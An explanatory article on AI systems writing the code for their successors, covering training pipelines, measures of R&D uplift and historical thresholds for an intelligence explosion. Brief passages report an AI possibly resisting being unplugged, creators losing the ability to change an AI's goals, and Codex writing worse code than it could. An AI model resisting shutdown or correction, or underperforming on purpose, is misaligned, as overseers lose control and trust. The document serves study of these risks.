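# AI systems that write the code for their own successors: the self-improvement threshold and what happened when it arrived

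## How an AI model is built, and what writing its successor's code means

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable AI systems, which in turn build the next, with little or no human work at each step. Writers on AI have discussed it since the 1960s as a point after which machines could far surpass human intelligence. Parts of the process are now routine. According to *When AI builds itself* (2026), by the American company Anthropic, the company's AI model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code accepted into its shared codebase by May 2026. Building a model also takes work other than writing code, so how close this comes to recursive self-improvement depends on what that work is and who does it.

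A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Fixed arithmetic on these numbers turns a piece of text into a prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word). A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It feeds the model a batch of text, calculates how each weight contributed to the model's prediction errors, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce those errors, and repeats the process with new batches a great many times. Training runs in phases, each starting from the weights the previous one left, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes.

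### From raw text to a finished model

Companies at the frontier publish little about how they build their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released the data, code and training logs for its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages in order. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

The team first gathered web pages, academic PDFs and code repositories, cleaned the text and removed duplicates. They then chose a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of roughly 9 trillion. Pretraining on this mix took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) and another 35 days on 1,024. Midtraining, a shorter phase, followed on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering. The team then trained the model on long documents so that it could handle long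 inputs. All three phases together took about 47 days.

The result is a base model, which continues text but is not yet a useful assistant. Post-training turns it into one. The Olmo team first trained the model to imitate worked examples, then to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finally used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, many of which a program can mark, and training strengthens whatever led to good marks. Post-training took about nine days, partly because theory gives little guidance and the team had to run each stage several times with different settings. The whole process, from the start of training to the final evaluation, took 56 days. At two dollars per chip-hour, it would cost $2.75 million. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists much the same stages for a model from September 2026.

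Evaluation goes on throughout. Before choosing the data mix for a large training run, the Olmo team tested candidate mixes on models of at most a billion parameters. Models that small often score no better than chance on hard tests, so the team also had to work out which small-scale measurements predict large-scale results.

Those 56 days leave out most of the computing. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that 82 per cent of the GPU-hours used for the Olmo 3 models, 6.85 million of 8.34 million, went into working out how to build them, through experiments, failed runs and comparisons of settings. For midtraining the share was 97.5 per cent. The paper also cites an estimate by Denain and Wu that final training runs account for only 10 to 23 per cent of research computing at three major AI companies.

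All of this runs on software that keeps thousands of chips working together, and the quality of that software matters a great deal. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Meta trains on 100,000 GPUs, something fails about every 18 minutes. Under the usual design, every chip then has to stop and restart together, which takes up to 10 minutes and can leave only 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44 per cent. The Meta team rewrote the system so that the chips form groups, each training its own copy of the model and regularly exchanging updates with the others. When a chip fails, its group drops out and catches up later while the others carry on. This raised useful training time to 80 per cent, so the same chips did about 1.8 times as much training.

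### Engineering, research and code

Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes nearly the same distinction between research engineers and research scientists, but notes that the two jobs overlap. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides a single study into four steps: having and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results.

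The engineering half involves code throughout. The Olmo release includes separate programs for processing data, removing duplicates, pretraining, post-training, running evaluations and keeping test questions out of the training data. An AI model can write or improve any of them. Other parts of the job involve writing little code. In an earlier Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted numbers to seven faulty machines, and some of the searches took days.

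The research half often leaves very little code. The proportions of a data mix may take weeks of experiments to settle but fill only a few lines in a settings file. Lübbering, Rutmann and colleagues' *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives some idea of the split. It credits nine people with building and experimenting with the data-curation infrastructure and one with the pretraining mixture, a contribution that would barely show up in a count of lines of code.

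When a model writes its successor's code, it writes the programs that gather the training data, adjust the new model's weights and test the result. Its own weights stay the same while it works. Toner and colleagues point out that current systems can't build up skills over time as people do. They work from their training data and what the task supplies. If Claude makes a training program twice as fast, the benefit goes to the next model the developer trains, and Claude itself becomes no more capable. Each round of improvement requires a new training run, which takes weeks of computing, and at present people decide when that run starts and what goes into it.

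### A ladder of involvement

Toner and colleagues sort the tasks of AI research into four levels, roughly from those that look easiest to automate to those that look hardest: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. Splitting engineering into two levels by how much of the code the AI writes, and adding a top level for work done without any people, makes six.

| Rung | The AI's part | A concrete task | What people still do |
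|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests a line | Completes a line in a function that loads training text | Write the program and accept or reject each suggestion |
| 2 | Writes a file | Writes a whole program that removes duplicate documents | Specify the program and review it |
| 3 | Runs a set experiment | Rewrites, runs and times a small training program until it is as fast as possible | Set the goal and the correctness checks |
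| 4 | Proposes experiments | Receives an open problem, forms hypotheses and designs the tests | Choose the problem and how to score answers |
| 5 | Chooses the research direction | Decides which problems to pursue next quarter and how much computing each gets | Approve the plan and supply the resources |
| 6 | Does the whole without people | Plans, trains and tests a successor | Nothing that progress depends on |

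The third task is a real test that Anthropic gives to every Claude model it releases. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude did far better. The fourth task resembles a project that Anthropic published the same month, in which Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the question and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

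Rung 5 depends on research judgment, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Rung 6 is full automation. Recursive self-improvement also requires that the successor can build a better model in its turn. Companies differ in how strictly they use the term, and much of the dispute over whether current systems show it is about which rung qualifies. Anthropic applies it to a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026, "We are not there yet." DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote of "early signs" of it in current systems. The article also cites sceptics who stress the gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that manage the entire project.

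Reaching the top rung would not determine how fast AI improves afterwards. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three steps: a more capable model supplies more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort yields a more capable model. Any of these effects can be weak. Extra labour achieves little if there are too few chips for its experiments, and some improvements in method may appear only when training runs get bigger.

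### Uplift, acceleration and time horizon

Uplift is how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it. It has become hard to measure because the comparison needs people who will work without AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in a trial in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 per cent slower. It started a second trial that August but judged the data unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to give up AI, which probably made the measured benefit too low.

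METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a later pilot, randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a ratio of 1.8. This ratio compares two models on one task, and no group worked without AI, so it cannot be compared with figures for AI against no AI.

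Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier reference period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated it at about two for that company, compared with the year before. Acceleration can differ widely from uplift, which is how many times more productive AI makes researchers. If an experiment takes a researcher two days to write and eight days to run on the chips, an AI that makes the researcher ten times as productive cuts the writing time to about five hours. The experiment now takes 8.2 days instead of 10, so an uplift of ten has made the work about 1.2 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole process can go. The researcher could use the spare time to prepare more experiments,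 but those need chips as well.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress to the uplift it would require. In this model, capability is the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", improvements in method that have the same effect as more computing power. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. If each normally supplies half the growth and compute keeps growing at its usual pace, the multipliers have to grow three times as fast for the total to double (½ + 3 × ½ = 2). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

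Finding multipliers takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, results rise only with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when the search speeds up, so Cotra estimates that doubling the pace takes an uplift of perhaps ten. Cotra calls this figure very uncertain, and it assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. It is less uncertain that uplift has to exceed the acceleration it produces, as long as other inputs matter and do not grow faster themselves.

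The third measure describes the models themselves. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR times experts on a large set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human times, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, not to how long the model works. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project, and that the tasks, mostly in software, are tidier than real work. By May 2026 METR had put the horizon of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or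 more. According to Anthropic, this was about the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported further fast gains in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and said such capabilities were getting harder to measure.

### Which rung

None of these measures shows which rung AI has reached. A researcher with a tenfold uplift may still be choosing every experiment, and a model that can finish a 16-hour task may be poor at judging which tasks are worth 16 hours. For each case since the 1960s, we therefore need to ask both which rung people were alarmed about and which rung AI had reached.

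The rough picture for late 2026 is that AI is well established on the first three rungs and has worked on the fourth within limits that people set. The evidence for the higher rungs is mostly negative. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. But Toner and colleagues caution that signs of progress on the upper rungs might not appear until shortly before full automation, and in January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for ideation or strategy.

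## The statements that made AI-built AI a point for alarm, 1965 to 2024

The best-known early statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good. Good set the threshold at an ultraintelligent machine, one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He expected this machine to design better machines, which would design better ones still, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

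In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), I. J. Good was largely in favour of building such a machine, though people often cite the paper as a warning. He began by claiming that human survival depended on building it early. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested a million times as much for the machine. He also allowed that its value might be negative, since it might make the human race redundant. He stated his main worry as a condition on his claim that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make: it had to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

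### Good's argument

Good put the argument in two sentences. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
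5. The better machine is also a better designer, so the step repeats, and machines leave human intelligence far behind.

The first step is a definition, so the only doubt is whether anyone will ever build such a machine. The physicist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that it would be uneconomical to stop at human level, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would then buy ultraintelligence. This was a guess, but if it is right, a machine at human level is already very close to ultraintelligence.

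In a 2010 paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers filled a gap in the fourth step. A better designer can improve on the first machine only if people built it by a method that more skill can extend. Copying a human brain neuron by neuron might not be such a method, because a more skilful copyist only makes a more exact copy. Chalmers therefore made an "extendible method" an explicit premise. He also lowered the starting point from a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything to one that is somewhat better than the best humans at designing intelligent machines.

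The argument depends on the fifth step. The first four yield one improvement and leave open how large the next will be. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third 5 per cent better than the second, the fourth 2.5 per cent better than the third, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but the series levels off about 21 per cent above the first machine. For an explosion, each gain in design skill has to bring a further gain that is not much smaller. Good wrote only that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers stated the assumption explicitly: more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He recognised that opponents could challenge the argument at this point.

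Good thought that until someone built an ultraintelligent machine and the explosion began, people and machines working very closely together would perhaps perform the best intellectual feats. The machine would contribute speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and the person would contribute imagination. He expected such partnerships to do well enough by about 1980 to attract large grants. This division of labor is close to the one between engineering and research at AI companies in 2026. But Good doubted that it was firm. He pointed out that much of what takes imagination for an amateur chess player is routine for a master, so a machine following routines might look imaginative even to its programmer. If research judgment is similar, AI could acquire it without any obvious break.

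Good's predicted dates were wrong. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a 1959 report in which he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. His argument is conditional, so the wrong dates don't refute it.

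### Programs that work on themselves

Other early writers set the condition lower. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) calls software that can improve itself a dream of computer scientists since their field began. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in the September 1966 issue of Scientific American that to improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. He wrote that once programs had "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", a rapid evolutionary process would begin, and he left open whether people could keep control of the machines. Scientific American reprints the passage in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*.

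Minsky also said that the programs of 1966 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Comparing the complexity of a program with that of the programs it can improve is still a useful test. When Claude speeds up a small training program, it recognises the improvement by timing the result, so it meets the second of Minsky's two requirements for that task. But a training program is far simpler than the model it produces, and no person or machine yet understands a large model's weights well enough to rewrite them by hand.

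Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, set the lowest condition. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) laid out seven milestones, from A (the workshop) to G (a machine many times as capable as the whole computer science community). Milestone C, which he called a "critical point", was a machine that could usefully work on the problem of self-improvement. It did not have to succeed alone or be as clever as a person.

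Two attempts to build a self-improving program had already fallen short. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could not get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko came closer. It worked by rules of thumb, some of which invented and changed rules, including themselves. It became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a human. But its changes to itself led to fewer and fewer further changes. Lenat had to weed out bad rules by hand, and the program eventually stalled.

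Solomonoff expected milestone C five or ten years after a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take anything from one year to fifty. That gives a range from 1991 to 2045. A machine with roughly human ability in science would follow a few years later (milestone E), and about ten years after that there would be enough such machines to match the whole computer science community (milestone F). Only then did his runaway growth begin, and he modelled it with two equations:

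dc/dt = R·x  and  d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is yearly spending on machines, on a scale where 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole starting community in a year at starting prices. The first equation says that cheaper computing adds artificial computer scientists faster. The second says that more computer scientists make computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double the computing power per dollar every four years, about the rate he saw in 1985. Together the equations give

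dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because growth depends on the square of *c*, the community reaches infinite size in a finite time at any level of spending. At *R* = 0.1, which Solomonoff took to mean ten million dollars a year, this takes about 11 years. He wrote that infinite results usually mean the equations have stopped applying, and he instead expected growth of at least a hundredfold over those 11 years. The weak point, as he acknowledged, was that computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and faith in the next one rested on past performance. Good's fifth step depends on the same assumption, that effort keeps producing gains of similar size.

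On this schedule, useful work on self-improvement comes more than twenty years before the machines greatly surpass the field. Solomonoff did not treat this as a cause for alarm. He worried about how society would cope with a century's worth of inventions in a single year, but expected the future to be "far more exciting than the wildest eras of the past".

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge did see danger, and tied it to intelligence rather than to any particular kind of work. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, caused by the creation of "entities with greater-than-human intelligence". Like Good, he thought that if people could build a machine as intelligent as themselves, more intelligent ones would soon follow. But he also listed routes that didn't require a superhuman computer. Large networks might "wake up"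 together with their users, biologists might improve the human brain, or people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman themselves. By that last route, an engineer with a very good coding agent could count as superhuman while still directing all the work.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the history of tools

People have used tools to make better tools for a very long time, and no toolmaker has taken over the world that way. The economist Robin Hanson built an objection on this in a 2008 blog debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts. ("Foom" is their word for a very fast takeoff.)

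Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor considering a company called UberTool. The company has found tools that are unusually good at improving one another. It plans to keep the best versions for its own toolmakers, improve them in secret, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. He then led a skilled team on the project for years, and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if a head start in self-improving tools could ever lead to a takeover, it should have done so here. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its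 tools had not made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson's explanation was that good tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He saw no reason why this would be different for a small team of AIs or a single AI.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools were "insufficiently recursive" for two reasons. First, they helped with only a small part of the work. Cutting and pasting text is much easier than retyping it, but most of the work of writing is thinking of what to write. Someone who overestimates the share of typing tenfold, for example, will expect a 20 per cent improvement and get 2 per cent. Second, most of the progress any team uses comes from elsewhere. If a company makes only 1 per cent of the advances it depends on, raising its own productivity by half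 speeds up its progress by 0.5 per cent. Yudkowsky wrote that it would be "a different story" if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work.

Yudkowsky argued that humans have greatly improved their sciences and machines, but the brain that does the improving has stayed much the same. In an AI that could redesign itself, the part doing the improving could improve too. His condition was therefore an AI that understood its own source code and design, and could rewrite itself to get better at making further improvements. He and others called the starting program a "seed AI".

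Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on *k*, the number of new fissions each fission sets off. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can work on its own code. If this makes it 20 per cent faster, and the extra speed lets it find a further improvement a fifth as large, then another a fifth as large again, *k* is 0.2 and the total gain levels off at 25 per cent. Eurisko stalled for a similar reason. If *k* is above 1, each round produces more than the last. He concluded that a process turned on itself should either level off or explode, and that anything like the steady pace of human progress was very unlikely.

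Hanson answered that economists had studied for decades which innovations speed up growth, while Yudkowsky relied on a new, untested theory that fitted history badly. The theory implied that writing and science had driven the great accelerations in growth, but Hanson objected that few early farmers could write and that what they wrote did little for farming. He thought farming began when people had gathered enough small discoveries about plants and animals to live in one place.

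Yudkowsky's answer to the problem of diminishing returns was also weak. He argued that evolution had not needed exponentially more time for each step towards the human brain, so an AI should not need exponentially more effort. But evolution and AI research are very different kinds of search, and AI researchers do find that easy ideas run out. The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic is neither flat nor explosive. That doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because people still direct the research there and the loop he described is not closed.

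Hanson's and Yudkowsky's arguments lead to much the same conclusion about AI-written code. Hanson doubted that tools would bring a sudden takeover at all, and Yudkowsky doubted it as long as people did most of the thinking. A coding agent that writes programs while researchers decide what to try is closer to Engelbart's word processor than to a seed AI, although it does far more of the work. Yudkowsky's first calculation shows that the share of the code that AI writes matters less than the share of the whole job that consists of writing code.

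In *New report*, the 2013 post announcing his longer study of the subject, Yudkowsky called the minimal conditions for starting an intelligence explosion a "great open uncertainty". He suspected that Good's starting point, ultraintelligence, was far above what was necessary. In a 2017 essay he argued that there would never be a clear fire alarm for advanced AI.

### The crossover and the plug

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the threshold by how much a system contributes to its own improvement, rather than by what it can do. He described the speed of improvement as the effort put into making the system more intelligent, weighted by how well that effort is directed, divided by the difficulty of making further progress. At first, nearly all the effort comes from the system's builders and the wider world. The system contributes more as it becomes more capable,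 and Bostrom called the point after which its own work drives most of its improvement the "crossover". If the difficulty stays constant and the system's contribution grows in proportion to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially after the crossover. If the difficulty rises fast enough, progress can still slow down.

The crossover comes before full automation, since people could still be doing almost half of the improving. It is also hard to locate. Bostrom wrote of a system improving itself, but present models help build their successors, so the definition fits only if the whole line of models counts as one system. Even then, the answer depends on how human and AI contributions are counted. If AI alone doubles the pace of progress, half of that progress would not have happened without it, so by one way of counting the company is exactly at the crossover, even if people chose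 every experiment. A company where AI writes four-fifths of the code could still be well short of the crossover if most of its progress comes from buying more chips and from a few researchers' ideas.

*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky the idea of a threshold beyond which an AI improves rapidly, and adds that its creators could then no longer change its goals. If so, an alarm raised only at the threshold would come too late, and people would need to act while the AI is still only helping. Partly for this reason, some AI companies later wrote self-improvement thresholds into their policies.

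Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive and chairman of Google, warned about self-improving AI in a television interview with George Stephanopoulos on "This Week" on 15 December 2024 (ABC News, *Chinese AI technology has caught up at a 'remarkable' speed*, 2024). He said, "When the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging it" (Confino, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, 2024).

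Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems* reports the exchange at greater length. Schmidt recommended thinking seriously about unplugging the systems, which is weaker than what some of the headlines said. He described a series of decisions in which people give AI agents more powerful goals and eventually tell the computer to "learn everything and do everything". When Stephanopoulos suggested that such a system might resist, Schmidt replied that "in theory" somebody had better have a hand on the plug, metaphorically.

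On television, Schmidt didn't say how anyone would recognise the moment. He was clearer in a talk at Harvard. According to *Eric Schmidt on recursive self-improvement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he used the technical term and told the audience that they were okay as long as the system "isn't busy learning on its own". By that standard, a model that writes code at an engineer's request has not reached the threshold. His television statement had no such limit, so a viewer could fairly take it to cover any AI that helps to improve AI.

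Unlike Schmidt's remark, three other prominent warnings from those years did not specify an event at which someone should act. Confino sets them beside his: Geoffrey Hinton's doubt that any path guaranteed safety, Sam Altman's worst case of "lights out for all of us" and Elon Musk's 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI "goes bad".

### Which conditions AI-written code meets

The conditions fall into three groups. The lowest requires only that AI usefully help improve AI, which it can do from the first rung of the ladder. The middle group requires design skill at least equal to a person's, which corresponds roughly to rungs 4 and 5. The highest requires the machine to do most of the improving, which is possible on rung 5 and certain on rung 6.

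| Who | Condition | Group | Does AI-written code under human direction meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity | Design skill, far above human | No |
| Minsky, 1966 | A program understands its own problem solving well enough to improve itself substantially | Design skill | Only on a generous reading |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | A machine can usefully work on self-improvement | Useful help | Yes |
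| Vinge, 1993 | Technology creates greater-than-human intelligence | Design skill, above human | Only if a person and an AI together count as superhuman |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | An AI redesigns itself and gets better at doing so | Most improvement from the machine | No |
| Chalmers, 2010 | A machine surpasses the best humans at designing intelligent machines | Design skill, just above human | No |
| Bostrom, 2014 | The system's own work drives most of its improvement | Most improvement from the machine | Not by itself |
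| Schmidt, 2024 | The system can self-improve, or learns on its own | Useful help, or most improvement from the machine | Only on the looser wording |

Of the eight statements, only Solomonoff's clearly covers AI-written code under human direction, and he was describing a milestone rather than giving a warning. Those by Minsky, Vinge and Schmidt could be read either way. The other four set conditions that a company could fail to meet even if AI wrote all of its code.

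## From code completion to coding agents, 2021 to 2025

AI took over the writing of code in small steps, starting with a tool that finished programmers' lines for them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT language model trained further on code from 54 million public projects on GitHub, where programmers store and share their work. A related model powered Copilot, an assistant that GitHub launched in the summer of 2021.

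Completion is ordinary next-token prediction. A developer types the start of a function, often with a comment describing what it should do, and the model predicts what is likely to come next. The suggestion appears in grey after the cursor, and the developer can accept it with a keystroke, edit it, or ignore it. Chen and colleagues wrote that the user "retains complete control over editing and acceptance of the generated code", and compared the tool to auto-complete in a document editor.

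To test Codex, the team wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem describes a function, and an answer counts as correct only if it passes all the problem's tests. With one attempt per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8 per cent, while GPT-3, which had no special training in code, solved none.

Codex did much better when tests were used to choose among its attempts. A second version, with extra training on correct stand-alone functions, solved 37.7 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. When it made 100 attempts at each problem and the researchers kept the one it rated most probable, the score was 44.5 per cent. When they kept any attempt that passed the tests, it was 77.5 per cent. The model could often write a correct function, but its probability ratings did not reliably identify which attempt was correct. Copilot had the same weakness, and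 it had no tests for a half-written program, so the developer had to check its suggestions.

Codex also performed poorly on long instructions. The team tested it on chains of simple text operations, such as converting a string to lower case and then removing every third character. Each added operation cut the success rate by a factor of two or three. At a factor of 2.5, five more operations would leave about 1 per cent of the original rate.

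This put Codex on the first rung of the ladder, or a little above it when it completed a whole function. A long section of the paper covers hazards, including programmers trusting the output too much, insecure code and effects on jobs. It also describes an alignment problem. When a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, and the gap grew with model size. In a security appendix, the team wrote that Codex might "accelerate some instances of machine learning development", since it was fairly good at routine machine-learning code. They were concerned that people might misuse the results. On a generous reading, though, the ability to write that routine code already met Solomonoff's condition of a machine that can usefully work on self-improvement. By then, four of the paper's authors, including Dario Amodei, had left OpenAI for Anthropic, which published *When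 AI builds itself* five years later.

### The Copilot trial

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, measured how much Copilot helped programmers. In May and June 2022 they recruited 95 freelancers and asked them to write a web server in JavaScript as fast as possible. The server had to read a request as text and return the right response, but didn't have to handle real network traffic. They randomly assigned 45 freelancers to use Copilot and 50 to work without it, and let everyone search the web. They timed each freelancer until the program passed 12 tests, and paid from $20 to $160 depending on speed.

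Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without, a reduction of 55.8 per cent, or an uplift of about 2.3. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is 21 to 89 per cent, or an uplift of 1.3 to 9. The trial is therefore good evidence that Copilot helped on this task, but weak evidence of how much.

The task also suited Copilot, because a small web server is a common exercise, participants didn't have to understand an existing codebase, and the tests defined success exactly. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that they had not studied large shared projects or code quality. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. In METR's early 2025 trial, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down.

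Peng and colleagues discussed their result in economic terms, pointing out that Americans in computing and mathematical jobs earned about 2 per cent of GDP, so a gain of this size across all of them would noticeably raise growth. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) built on the same 55.8 per cent figure and described a "large and growing benefit" from Copilot. Peng and colleagues did not treat AI research as a special case in the trial paper.

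### From single functions to whole codebases

Professional programmers spend much of their time changing existing programs, and a bug report rarely identifies which file to open. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a test of this work from the history of 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes) and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

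For each task, a model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce an edit. The edit succeeds only if the tests for the issue now pass and the tests of the program's existing functions still pass. The codebases average 438,000 lines, and the human fixes add or remove an average of 33 lines.

The models of 2023 could not take in that much text, so a search program picked out files whose wording resembled the issue. When limited to 27,000 tokens, it missed every relevant file in almost half the cases. The model then wrote its edit without running any code. Claude 2, the best model in the original test, solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks, and the standard patching program could not apply more than half of its edits because of their format. Claude 3 Opus later solved 3.79 per cent. When the researchers cut the relevant files down to the lines that needed changing,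 plus 15 lines either side, Claude 3 Opus solved 9.39 per cent. Finding the right place to edit was a large part of the difficulty, but the model still failed most tasks when this was done for it.

A coding agent can search for the relevant code itself and make more than one attempt at a fix. The model receives the issue and a set of commands for searching, opening and editing files and for running programs. It chooses a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses the next one. Typically the agent reproduces the bug, finds and changes the code responsible, and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error messages and tries something else. An early example was SWE-agent, which *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (2024) describes as using an "Agent-Computer Interface", in effect a set of tools designed for a model.

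By running tests, an agent can partly tell which of its attempts works, which Codex had no way to do. The check is only partial because an agent working on SWE-bench does not see the tests that decide its score, so it has to rely on the project's existing tests or write its own.

Some of the original tasks were also faulty. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) cites overly specific tests, vague problem descriptions and software that was hard to set up. In 2024 OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team on a corrected version, SWE-bench Verified. Scores on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

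According to Anthropic, models' scores on SWE-bench rose from low single digits to nearly 100 per cent in two years. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that would take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks.

Jimenez and colleagues wrote that progress on their benchmark would be a step towards models that are "more practical, intelligent, and autonomous". The benchmark measures a narrow kind of autonomy. In every task, someone has already noticed a problem, decided it was worth fixing and written it down, so a model could score 100 per cent without ever choosing what to work on.

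### Coding agents reach developers

From 2023 to early 2025, people at Anthropic used chatbots to generate short pieces of code, which they copied into their text editors. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025, when AI still wrote only a few per cent of the company's merged code. GitHub announced an agent mode for Copilot the same month. OpenAI followed in April with Codex CLI, which reused the name of its 2021 model, and Google released Gemini CLI in June.

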